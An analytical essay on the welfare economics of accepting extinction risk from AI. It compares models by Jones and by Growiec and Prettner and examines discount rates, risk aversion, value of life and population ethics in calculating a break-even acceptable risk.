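The preferred case combines a γ of 1.5 with a discount rate of 3 per cent, which gives an acceptable risk of 0.28 per cent. This figure appears in one passage as 0.0028 per cent, evidently because a probability was not converted to a percentage. Slower growth lowers the acceptable risk further. With 5 per cent growth and the same discount rate, it is 8.7 per cent under logarithmic utility and about 0.1 per cent at γ = 1.5.

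Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their table supports this only for logarithmic utility. With logarithmic utility, each year of growth adds the same amount to yearly welfare indefinitely, so the advantage of faster growth keeps widening. A patient planner gives more weight to the later years, when that advantage is largest. If utility has a ceiling, the advantage eventually disappears, and more patience mostly lowers the acceptable risk, as it does in Jones's model.

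The gap between the two papers is much harder to explain by growth or discounting. At γ = 2, Jones finds an acceptable risk of several per cent, and Growiec and Prettner find about one in a hundred thousand. The main cause is the zero of the welfare scale. Jones chooses his constant so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner use

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is zero when consumption is 1, a level they interpret as bare subsistence. Their logarithmic results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 2, welfare is then 1 − 1/47,000, so close to the ceiling of 1 that almost nothing remains to gain.

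These numbers also imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption at γ = 1, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. With consumption of $40,000, a year of life at γ = 2 would be worth almost $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000. People who valued their lives that highly would rarely take even small risks, such as crossing a road.

If the subsistence level is instead set so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. At γ = 2 it rises from 12 in a million to about 8 per cent, and under logarithmic utility it rises from 45 to 59 per cent. These illustrative recalculations use their growth rates and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion a planner would avoid such AI unless it were almost completely safe.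 That conclusion depends much more on an implausibly high value of life than on risk aversion.

### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also estimate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to have a perfectly safe AI instead of a risky one. They report figures only for logarithmic utility, because at higher values of γ the planner would give up almost all consumption or prefer to have no AI at all.

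The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, assuming 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. The share is at least 69 per cent at all the growth and discount rates tested. With the same growth and discount rates as in the first example, the planner would give up about 25 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 per cent chance fifty years later. This share is at least 12 per cent at all the rates tested.

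The same planner would accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction if the only alternative were to have no AI. This is consistent with being willing to give up seven-eighths of consumption, because a future of 30 per cent growth is so valuable under logarithmic utility that it justifies a large risk, and even a tenth of its value is worth a great deal. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds. At 30 per cent growth, consumption multiplies eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it delays every later level of income by seven years.

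These estimates depend less on the zero of the welfare scale than the acceptable risks do. With a year of life worth six years' consumption, the planner would still give up about 80 per cent to remove the 10 per cent risk. They do depend on the extraordinary growth that follows. Growiec and Prettner infer that the world is spending far too little on making AI safe, since actual spending is close to zero per cent of global consumption. The size of the gap makes this plausible, but a willingness to pay for complete safety does not show how much safety money can buy, a subject Jones (2025) takes up in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*

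### From everyday risks to extinction

The value of a year of life is estimated from small risks. Valuing a life at $10 million means that a person will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Jones applies this value to risks thousands of times larger, and relies on the shape of the utility function to adjust for the difference in scale. The value is also uncertain. At γ = 2, valuing a year of life at 3 years' consumption instead of 6 raises the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 12.5 per cent, and valuing it at 12 lowers the acceptable risk to 3.8 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, the same range of values moves the acceptable risk only between 34 and 28 per cent. Jones's results for longer lives are therefore much less sensitive to the value of a year of life than his results for income.

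A harder problem is that people's choices reveal how much they mind their own deaths, but extinction involves more than individual deaths. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. He acknowledges that many people regard the first as worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the risks he calculates to be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner give one reason to distinguish the two in *The Paradox of Doom*: having children can partly make up for individual deaths, but nobody is left to have children after an extinction.

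Trying several discount rates does not account for extra aversion to extinction when the risk is immediate. In their later paper, Growiec and Prettner suggest that it does, because any extra weight people put on extinction would simply add to the discount rate. But in their own results for γ = 2, raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 per cent makes the planner accept six times as much risk, whereas extra aversion to extinction should make the planner accept less.

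A negative value for the catastrophe, Vc, represents the attitude better. If the end of humanity counts as the loss of the whole future without AI plus a further loss of the same size, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.7 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, it falls from 30 to 18 per cent. Everyday choices about safety cannot show whether this further loss is the right size, because none of them puts humanity at risk.

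Setting the welfare of death at zero causes a problem at low incomes. At γ = 2, Jones's function assigns zero welfare to an American who consumes about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the average. At γ = 3, that level rises to about $11,000. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most people in history did. Taken literally, the function would count most lives ever lived as worse than no life, which is hard to believe.

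Logarithmic utility reaches zero only at about $100 a year, so it largely avoids the problem of giving poor people's lives a negative value. The error matters little when the function describes a rich country deciding whether to become richer, because incomes in the model only go up. But it makes the calibration unsuitable for a decision on behalf of the whole world, because many of the people exposed to the risk are poor. A function that gives poor people's lives a positive value and still flattens out for the rich would need a different shape from any of Jones's three.

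Estimates of γ come from people's behaviour over ordinary ranges of income. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates mostly above 1 and take 1.5 as realistic. They also warn that γ in these models represents both how willing people are to accept uneven consumption over time and how willing they are to gamble with survival, and these attitudes need not go together. Estimates from present incomes can give only indirect evidence on whether welfare has a ceiling, because that question concerns incomes that almost nobody has ever had.

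Jones does not report results for γ = 1.5, but they can be calculated directly from his second model. The ceiling is 8 units, and the acceptable risk is about 10 per cent for 10 per cent growth and 17 per cent for infinite consumption. If mortality is also halved, these figures rise to 34 and 38 per cent. As γ falls from 3 to nearly 1, the acceptable risk rises from about 2 to 35 per cent for income alone, and from about 27 to 57 per cent with longer lives.

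At the logarithmic end of that range, an average American who expects no income growth would accept up to a 28 per cent chance of immediate death in return for ten times the income. Someone who would refuse that offer has a reason to use a higher γ, or a higher value of life, when all of humanity is at stake.

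## Which discount rate to use

The break-even formula needs a discount rate for welfare, but most published rates apply to money. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, connects the two:

consumption discount rate = ρ + γg,

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. To derive it, suppose a person will receive a little extra consumption in t years. The welfare it adds is proportional to c^(−γ), so if consumption grows at g, that welfare shrinks by a factor of e^(−γgt). Pure time preference shrinks it by a further e^(−ρt), and the product of the two is e^(−(ρ + γg)t). Economists call γg the wealth effect.

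Applying the money rate to welfare would count rising wealth twice. Suppose ρ is 0.5 per cent, γ is 1 and consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, so the money rate is 2.5 per cent. A technology will give everyone an extra $100 in 35 years, when people consume twice as much as now. The $100 will then add half as much welfare as it would today, and discounting for pure time preference lowers that fraction to 0.42. Discounting the $100 directly at 2.5 per cent also gives 0.42. An analyst who converts the money into welfare and then discounts at 2.5 per cent gets 0.21, half the correct value.

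British officials avoid this mistake with health. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), a supplement to the government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, sets a rate of 3.5 per cent for most effects but 1.5 per cent for effects on health and life. The difference is the wealth effect, which the Treasury leaves out of the health rate because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money, let its price rise by about 2 per cent a year, and discount it at the ordinary rate. They note that this gives practically the same present value.

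The Ramsey rule is reliable only for small changes, because a technology that multiplies or ends consumption changes g. Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis instead of a standard rate for projects large enough to affect economic growth. Comparing V0 with V1 is such an analysis, so an official rate would be the wrong input even if it were correct.

### What the official rates contain

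The parts of the official British rate are still useful because one of them is an estimate of ρ. The table compares the Treasury's February guidance with the values Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026.

| Part of the rate | HM Treasury, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wealth effect (γ × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
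| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards market rates and other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Allowance for risk (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Total, first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |

The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had cut the headline rate to 3 per cent and had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

The 1 per cent allowance for risk could easily mislead someone calculating p*. The Treasury's guidance calls it "catastrophic risk", but Freeman and Groom found that it mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified quantities. As a yearly chance of extinction, it would be at least five times the estimates in *A formula for success* (2020), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change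 for the British government, used 0.1 per cent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century works out at about 0.2 per cent a year.

Freeman and Groom keep the figure of 1 per cent but interpret it as a premium for the tendency of public projects to bring the most benefit when the country is already doing well. For projects whose benefits come in bad times, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend a premium of −0.5 per cent.

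The risk of a rare economic disaster, such as a depression, enters the discount rate as a negative term because the survivors would be poor and would value extra resources highly. The risk of extinction raises the rate because nobody would be left to use those resources, so a single "catastrophe" term cannot represent both dangers.

The Treasury's notation makes double counting more likely, because it uses ρ for the sum of pure time preference and catastrophe risk (L), which is 1.5 per cent. Suppose an analyst puts that figure into the break-even formula and then adds a hazard that the technology raises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, which counts catastrophe twice. With a gain ratio of 1.25 and a constant population, the acceptable risk is 15 per cent, about twice the 7 per cent that results from using the Treasury's pure time preference of 0.5 per cent.

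A general allowance for catastrophe has another fault here, because it reduces the value of both options equally. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, gives a test for when such an allowance is legitimate. An analyst may include an event in the discount rate only if its probability does not depend on the choice, and everything after it would be equally good or bad whatever the choice. Extinction by asteroid meets both conditions when the choice is whether to build a flood barrier. But if a technology may itself cause or prevent extinction, the probability of extinction depends on the choice, so the analyst has to keep the hazards with and without the technology separate, as h0 and h1.

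American practice is less helpful because its rates come from market returns, which do not separate time preference from growth or risk. In Circular A-4 of 2003, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use 3 per cent, roughly what savers earned on long-term government debt, and 7 per cent, the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies may also test a lower positive rate when effects fall on later generations. A 2023 revision replaced both figures with 2 per cent, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated. Both of the 2003 rates discount money, so using either as ρ would repeat the error in the $100 example.

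### Does a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner ask how people should change their discounting when they come to believe extinction is more likely. Births can offset individual deaths for a dynasty but not for a selfish person, and nothing offsets extinction.

Suppose that everyone faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of individual death, that births exactly replace the dead, and that the extinction hazard is 0.2 per cent. With no pure time preference, the selfish person discounts at about 1.2 per cent and the head of the dynasty at 0.2 per cent. If both then learn that the hazard is 1 per cent, their rates rise to 2 and 1 per cent. The future loses 40 per cent of its value for the selfish person and 80 per cent for the head of the dynasty, so news of extinction risk is more damaging to the long-term plans of people who care about their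 descendants.

Growiec and Prettner call the resulting loss of incentive to prevent extinction destabilising, because a society becomes less willing to pay to reduce the danger as the danger grows. This process is driven by the hazard people believe they face, which may differ from the real one.

The incentive to prevent a separate, one-off danger does weaken, as the earlier example showed. The incentive need not weaken when people can reduce the background hazard itself, because success then also lowers the rate at which they discount. If a society enjoys W units of welfare a year, permanently cutting its hazard from h to h − Δ is worth

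W/(ρ + h − Δ) − W/(ρ + h) = WΔ / [(ρ + h)(ρ + h − Δ)].

A higher h increases the denominator, as Growiec and Prettner argue, but it may also increase Δ, the amount of risk that can be removed. The illustrative figures below assume 100 units of welfare a year, a pure time preference of 1 per cent and a constant population.

| Present hazard | Value of removing it entirely | Value of halving it | Value of cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
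|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 1,667 | 758 | 758 |
| 1% a year | 5,000 | 1,667 | 263 |
| 5% a year | 8,333 | 1,190 | 28 |

The paradox is real if prevention can remove only a fixed amount of risk. A 0.1-percentage-point cut loses about two-thirds of its value when the hazard rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. A greater danger always strengthens the case for prevention that can remove the whole hazard. Halving the hazard becomes more valuable as the hazard rises to about 1.4 per cent a year, then less valuable, because the remaining half would soon end civilisation anyway.

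Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk. But belief in success is not enough, since the 0.1-point cut succeeds and still loses value. The incentive grows only if the same effort removes more risk when the risk is higher. That seems likely when a single identifiable activity creates most of the danger and people can stop it, and less likely when the hazard comes from many unrelated sources. For example, evidence that a new weapon is dangerous strengthens the case for controlling that weapon but weakens the case for deflecting asteroids.

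### The case for zero pure time preference

After accounting for the wealth effect and the hazard, the remaining dispute is whether welfare should count for less merely because it comes later. Ramsey called discounting for this reason "ethically indefensible" in his 1928 paper on saving. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks a person's pain matters less because it happens a thousand miles away, and a distance of a thousand years seems no better a reason to discount it.

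Even a low rate has large effects over long periods. Oxera calculates that at the British government's rate of 0.5 per cent, the welfare of people alive in 139 years counts half as much as that of people alive now. The Stern Review rejected pure time preference for this reason and discounted welfare only for the chance of extinction. The review influenced the Treasury, whose February guidance asks officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference when a project's effects last longer than 50 years.

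Freeman and Groom want to end this test. They argue that officials should report a single present value and show the undiscounted benefits over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. This may work for a railway, but in a break-even calculation it would remove the comparison most likely to change the answer.

The philosopher John Broome argues that pure time preference makes the importance of an event depend on the date of the person judging it. Someone who lived before Julius Caesar and discounted at a steady rate would have counted the deaths in the World Wars as less bad than those in Caesar's wars, because the World Wars were two thousand years further off. People today find that absurd, and the earlier person could have foreseen that they would.

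Mintz-Woo replies that the two judges differ in what they know. People today are certain that the World Wars happened, while someone in antiquity could only have guessed at the future and should have discounted for the chance that the people affected would never exist. This is a good defence of discounting for risk, but it does not answer Broome's objection to pure time preference. Even if the earlier person had known for certain that both sets of wars would happen, leaving no risk to discount for, a pure time preference would still have given less weight to the later deaths.

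Mintz-Woo's own estimate for climate policy illustrates the same point. His rate is 0.12 per cent a year, made up of 0.1 per cent for human extinction from causes other than climate and 0.01 per cent each for the possibilities that people will have left the Earth and that people on Earth will have become immune to its climate. All three are probabilities, so in the break-even formula they are hazards, or something close to hazards, and ρ is zero. His disagreement with Parfit and Broome is then mostly about how to represent these probabilities. Broome would list each possible future with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo accepts this as the ideal but thinks a discount rate is more practical, because an analyst using one need not decide how bad extinction is. This advantage is lost when the decision is whether to risk extinction, since the analyst then has to judge how bad it would be.

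### The case for a positive rate

Economists often defend a positive rate by pointing to how people behave, but the evidence varies enormously. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average person discounted at about 33 per cent a year, while economists modelling whole economies usually assume about 5 per cent. At 33 per cent, welfare ten years away would count for about 6 per cent of welfare today, and no government could plan a school on that basis. These experiments also measure how people value their own future welfare. Someone who spends their savings early is choosing for their own old age, and that gives them no authority over the welfare of strangers not yet born.

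Surveys of experts ask more directly about social choices. The 0.5 per cent in the British rate comes from the median answer in one such survey, but Oxera points out that the survey did not separate pure time preference from the risk of catastrophe. Some respondents may have believed that ρ is zero and reported only the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom keep 0.5 per cent but acknowledge that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce.

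A more serious argument for a positive rate of pure time preference (ρ) is that a zero rate would require people alive today to sacrifice too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under certain other assumptions, a zero rate would mean the present generation should save more than two-thirds of its income for later ones. He thought this implausibly high and concluded that ρ must be positive.

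The best saving rate also depends heavily on assumptions other than ρ. In the simplest model of saving, where wealth always earns the same return, the best rate at ρ = 0 is 1/γ, or 67 per cent when γ is 1.5, 50 per cent when it is 2, and 33 per cent when it is 3. Keeping γ at 1.5 and raising ρ to 1 per cent, with a return of 5 per cent, lowers the saving rate only to 53 per cent. Someone who finds the sacrifice excessive could therefore choose a higher γ, on the grounds that extra consumption matters less to richer descendants. Parfit instead argued that if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require, people should say so openly, because a discount rate would also excuse them from preventing terrible harms to later people when doing so takes almost no sacrifice.

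When the choice is whether to adopt a risky technology, zero time preference can require people to risk their lives for later generations. In the earlier example, where success raises welfare by a quarter and halves a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, a planner with zero time preference would accept a 60 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The people alive now would bear that risk, while most of the benefit would go to people living centuries later. They would probably die, a greater sacrifice than the two-thirds of income that Arrow's generation would lose. Parfit's answer still applies, since a limit on what the living must risk for others would address the problem directly. But anyone who accepts such a limit no longer decides by expected total welfare alone, so p* is not enough to determine whether they should adopt the technology.

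Arrow also thought people may reasonably care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. Philosophers call this kind of reason agent-relative because it depends on who is acting. For example, a parent has a reason to feed their own child that a neighbour lacks. Every generation is closer to its children than to its distant descendants, so agent-relative reasons could justify giving later people less weight.

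Special concern for one's own descendants does not justify a constant yearly discount rate. Concern may fall from children to grandchildren, but there is little reason for it to keep falling at the same rate between the twentieth generation and the fortieth, since both consist of strangers. Parfit added that special concern for one's own family does not make it acceptable to inflict grave harm on others, and a gamble with extinction puts everyone at risk. Family concern is a much stronger reason to discount for a private person choosing how much to leave to their heirs than for a government acting for the public.

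Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary version, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes and so counts for about half as much. In their model, this makes a genetic lineage impatient even when the population is constant. This is doubtful because in a constant population each parent has two children on average, so the expected number of copies of a gene does not fall from one generation to the next. Even a correct evolutionary account would explain why people are impatient without showing that they should be.

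The arguments for a zero rate seem stronger when ρ means only the weight that later welfare deserves. The best arguments for a positive rate concern either risk, which belongs in h, or limits on sacrifice, which a discount rate represents poorly.

### When the right rate is uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that averaging the candidate rates, when it is unclear which is right, gives too little weight to the distant future. His uncertainty was about the return that investments will earn over the coming centuries. If that return will stay constant at an unknown level, an analyst should average the discounted values at each possible rate. The single rate that gives the same result falls as the date moves further away.

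Suppose that discount rates of 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely. A payment of $100 due in a century is worth about $37 today at the lower rate and 67 cents at the higher one, an average of almost $19. At the average rate of 3 per cent, it would be worth only $5. The single rate that gives $19 is about 1.7 per cent. The equivalent rate is 2.8 per cent for a payment due in ten years and 1.2 per cent for one due in 300 years. It falls as the payment becomes more distant because nearly all of the average value then comes from the possibility that the discount rate is low.

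Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out that the reasoning seems to reverse if one compares the options by their value at the end of the period. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $2.70 at 1 per cent and $148 at 5 per cent, so the high rate dominates the average. In a joint 2010 paper, Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case. If the uncertainty persists, the discount rate again declines towards its lowest possible value.

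In Britain, the February guidance likewise lowers the rate from 3.5 per cent to 3 per cent after 30 years and to 2.5 per cent after 75, because the values used to calculate it are uncertain. Freeman and Groom recommend 3, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent over the same periods. They found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Their schedule rests on the possibility that growth will settle at a permanently lower level. That uncertainty concerns the wealth effect, which a calculation in welfare leaves out, so the declining schedule should not carry over to ρ.

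The same averaging can be applied to the ethical dispute over ρ. Suppose a planner gives equal credence to a ρ of zero and a ρ of 1.5 per cent, and the technology again offers a gain ratio of 1.25 and cuts the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The acceptable risk is 60 per cent at the first rate and 25 per cent at the second. Averaging each of V0 and V1 across the two views gives 58 per cent, close to the answer for a ρ of zero, whereas using the average rate of 0.75 per cent gives 28 per cent.

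The 58 per cent figure implicitly treats a unit of welfare this year as equally important on both views. The patient view then dominates the result because the total at stake is far larger on that view. If the planner instead treats the whole future without the technology as equally important on both views, the acceptable risk is 48 per cent. Weitzman's argument does not need such a choice of scale, since his possible rates are predictions about one world and a dollar today is worth the same under each. Rival moral views do need one, because no fact determines how to convert value on one view into value on the other.

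### Which disagreements change the verdict

We can now find p* for the rates defended in this dispute. Those who reject pure time preference use zero, and the British government uses 0.5 per cent. The climate economist William Nordhaus, who chose his values to match market returns, used 1.5 per cent in his 2007 and 2008 work. Models of whole economies often use about 5 per cent. The table gives the acceptable risk of extinction at each rate for the same illustrative technology as before, with a gain ratio of 1.25 and a constant population.

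| Pure time preference (ρ) | Hazard falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | Hazard does not change | Hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | none |
| 0.5% | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 22% | 20% | 18% |

The choice between 1.5 and 5 per cent, the widest disagreement in the literature, makes little difference here. It changes the acceptable risk by about three percentage points, and nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe that precisely. The choice between zero and the British figure of 0.5 per cent matters far more. It determines whether a 40 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable for a technology that makes the future safer, and whether introducing a technology that makes the future more dangerous would be a mistake even if the introduction itself were perfectly safe.

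These differences depend on how ρ compares with the hazard. If the technology cut a hazard of 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk would still be 60 per cent at a discount rate of zero, but 47 per cent at a rate of 0.5 per cent and 36 per cent at 1.5 per cent. People who think civilisation is already in great danger therefore have less reason to argue about the ethics of discounting, because they expect a short future whichever rate they use.

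Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about both ρ and γ. The climate debate focused mostly on ρ, but their difference over γ (Stern used 1 and Nordhaus used 2) would matter more for a technology that only makes people richer, without changing the hazard or the population. In the earlier table for consumption that would otherwise stay constant, a tenfold rise justified a risk of anywhere from 8 to 28 per cent, depending only on γ.

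## Who counts and how the population grows

A technology that lengthens lives or opens new places to live changes how many people there will be. Whether the extra people make the gamble more attractive depends on whose welfare counts. On the total view, an outcome is better if the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is greater, so extra people with good lives are a gain. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever the society chooses. The same technology can have a p* near 0 on one view and near 1 on the other.

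### Growth that never stops

The total view subtracts population growth from the discount rate, so each percentage point of growth cancels a percentage point of time preference or hazard. As population growth after success approaches ρ + h1, the value of success increases without limit and p* falls to zero.

For example, suppose ρ is 1 per cent, the hazard is 0.1 per cent with or without the technology, the gain ratio is 1.25, and the population stays constant if the society refuses the technology. If the population also stays constant after success, p* is 0.80. It drops to 0.44 if the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year after success, and to 0.07 if it grows by 1 per cent. At 1.1 per cent growth the sum diverges, and any positive chance of survival seems enough. Above 1.1 per cent the formula gives a meaningless negative p*.

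The LessWrong author harsimony found the same problem in Jones's second model. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the minimum survival probability falls linearly as population growth after AI rises. harsimony writes that it is basically zero at growth of 2 per cent a year, although the post's closing list implies 48 per cent at that rate. With Jones's effective discount rate of 2 per cent and present growth of 1 per cent, the minimum reaches zero at growth of 3 per cent. Growth that fast is more plausible if AI systems or emulations of human brains count as people, because software is easy to copy.

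The problem comes from assuming that the population grows exponentially forever. If today's 8.2 billion people increased by 1 per cent a year, they would outweigh the Earth in about 3,000 years, at 50 kilograms each. After 10,000 years there would be more than a thousand people for every atom in the Earth. The years after the first 3,000 account for only about 5 per cent of the value of success if the effective discount rate after success is 0.1 per cent, but 74 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent. When p* is near zero, it depends almost entirely on populations too large to exist.

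### Populations with limits

Demographers expect the human population to stop growing fairly soon. The United Nations (2024) projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, or about 0.4 per cent a year, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. These are still the latest UN figures because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, as [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* (2026) reports. The newsletter also notes that in 1984 the UN predicted the date of the eight-billionth birth to within a few months. That forecast was accurate over four decades, but a patient planner's p* depends on population growth over many centuries.

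If the technology changes neither the population path nor the hazard, p* is still 1/G, whatever the shape of the path. A population peak followed by a decline therefore affects p* only if success would change the path or the hazard.

The table below gives illustrative values of p* for several population paths after success. Without the technology, the population rises to 10.3 billion over 60 years and then shrinks indefinitely by 0.5 per cent a year, a rate chosen for the example. Every case uses a gain ratio of 1.25 and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

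| Population after success | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5% | ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same peak and decline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rises to 10.3 billion, then constant | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Grows 1% a year to 82 billion, then constant | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Grows with the settlement of space | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Grows 1% a year for ever | any positive chance | any positive chance | 0.31 |

Nothing travels faster than light, so space settlement can at best expand as a sphere whose radius grows at a steady speed. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows with the cube of time. The row for space settlement therefore assumes a population proportional to (1 + t/1000)³, which is 8 times today's after 1,000 years and 1,331 times after 10,000. The growth rate starts at 0.3 per cent a year, falls below 0.1 per cent after 2,000 years and keeps falling towards zero, so the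 sum is finite whenever ρ + h is positive, however small.

Unlimited settlement eventually produces far more people than growth to a ceiling of 82 billion, but it takes much longer. At a time preference of 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the early growth to the ceiling is worth more and justifies a larger gamble. Unlimited settlement justifies the larger gamble only at zero time preference.

Just preventing the population decline also lowers p* from 0.80 to 0.17 for a planner with no time preference, because a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year loses value as fast as a constant one facing an extra hazard of 0.5 per cent a year. If the population would level off at its peak even without the technology, p* would return to 0.80. The assumed birth rate after 2100 can therefore matter much more than a 25 per cent gain in everyone's welfare.

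### Making extra people count for less

harsimony changes how much extra people count instead of limiting growth. The post first replaces the number of people alive each year with its logarithm, so that going from one billion people to two billion adds as much as going from ten billion to twenty billion. This follows the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's money and avoids ruin. harsimony worries that a society using the original rule would gamble repeatedly until it lost everything. Five gambles in a row, each with a 52 per cent risk, would leave a 2.5 per cent chance of survival.

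If the starting population is set to 1, its logarithm after t years is nt, and the discounted sum of nt is n/ρ². The minimum survival probability is then roughly n0/n1, with an adjustment for income. It falls as growth after success rises, but never reaches zero. A further version puts a ceiling on the value of population, like the ceiling on the value of consumption when γ is above 1. harsimony reports these results for growth of 1 per cent a year without AI and 2 per cent with it:

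| Model | Acceptable risk | Minimum survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% | 70% |
| Total view with the higher growth rate | 52% | 48% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% | 64% |
| Population value with a ceiling | 8% | 92% |

The logarithmic version has a serious flaw. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, arguing that shifting a utility function makes no difference, but this shift changes p* because the value of extinction stays at zero. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, a society that kept today's population for ever would score zero, the same as an extinct one. If the formula counts people individually, the logarithm of today's population is about 23. At a ρ of 3 per cent, raising population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year then justifies a risk of only about 1.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the starting population is 1. (Both figures leave out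 any gain in income.) A strict logarithm gives a population of zero a value of minus infinity, which would rule out any risk of extinction.

The version with a ceiling avoids that extreme, but population growth hardly affects its result. harsimony found that at today's population the curve is so flat that the minimum survival probability stays at 92 per cent whatever the growth rate. Higher income accounts for nearly all of the 8 per cent risk that is acceptable. As a check, Jones's model with a constant population, a γ of 2 and a ρ of 3 per cent gives an acceptable risk of 8.6 per cent for infinite consumption.

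Limiting the growth path seems the better remedy. It removes the divergence without making the value of a life depend on how many other people are alive, and people can investigate physical limits.

### Astronomical waste

The total view gives enormous weight to a future in space. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that the stars within reach could support vastly more people than Earth, so each year of delay in settling them loses a huge number of possible lives. But he argued that safety matters far more than speed, because at zero discounting, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

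The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a successful civilisation would enjoy the same enormous welfare every year until a date T years from now, and that its chance of success is p. Waiting D years shortens that future to T − D years but raises the chance to p + 0.01. Waiting and going ahead are equally good when

(p + 0.01)(T − D) = pT, so D = 0.01T/(p + 0.01).

If T is a billion years and waiting raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, D is 10 million years. If waiting raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, D is almost 20 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so both T and D could be larger.

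A delay of ten million years is worthwhile only if waiting is extremely safe. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year during the delay, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point gain in survival probability. At a hazard of one in a million a year, the longest worthwhile delay is about 10,000 years. Even without any hazard, a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the longest worthwhile delay from ten million years to ten.

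The break-even probability p* also depends heavily on what happens if the technology is refused. If refusal meant staying on Earth for ever, success might be worth a million times as much as refusal, and p* would be one in a million. If refusal meant reaching the same future safely a century later, it would lose only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the acceptable risk would be one in ten million. The same ethical view can therefore recommend taking an almost suicidal risk or being extremely cautious, depending on whether refusal prevents that future or only delays it.

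### The average view

On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, however many people there are. In one version, a planner averages welfare over the people alive each year and then adds up the discounted yearly averages. The effective discount rate no longer includes population growth and becomes ρ + h, so population growth alone cannot make the sum diverge. A year without people has no average, so the planner must assign it a value, usually zero.

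Another version averages over everyone who ever lives, which can make extinction count as no worse than refusing the technology. Suppose 100 billion people have lived, with an average lifetime welfare of 2 units, and 100 billion more would live equally good lives if the society refused the technology. Success would raise the later lives to 2.5 units and the overall average to 2.25. Extinction would leave the average at 2, the same as refusing (ignoring the lives cut short). Vc then equals V0 and p* is zero, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. That is a strong reason not to use this version to judge such gambles.

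### Counting only people alive now

A person-affecting planner ignores people whose existence depends on the choice. A technology this important would change who meets whom and when they have children, so almost nobody born much later would exist whichever choice is made. In practice, the planner therefore counts only people alive now. This group can only shrink, so its mortality replaces population growth and most of the hazard in the calculation.

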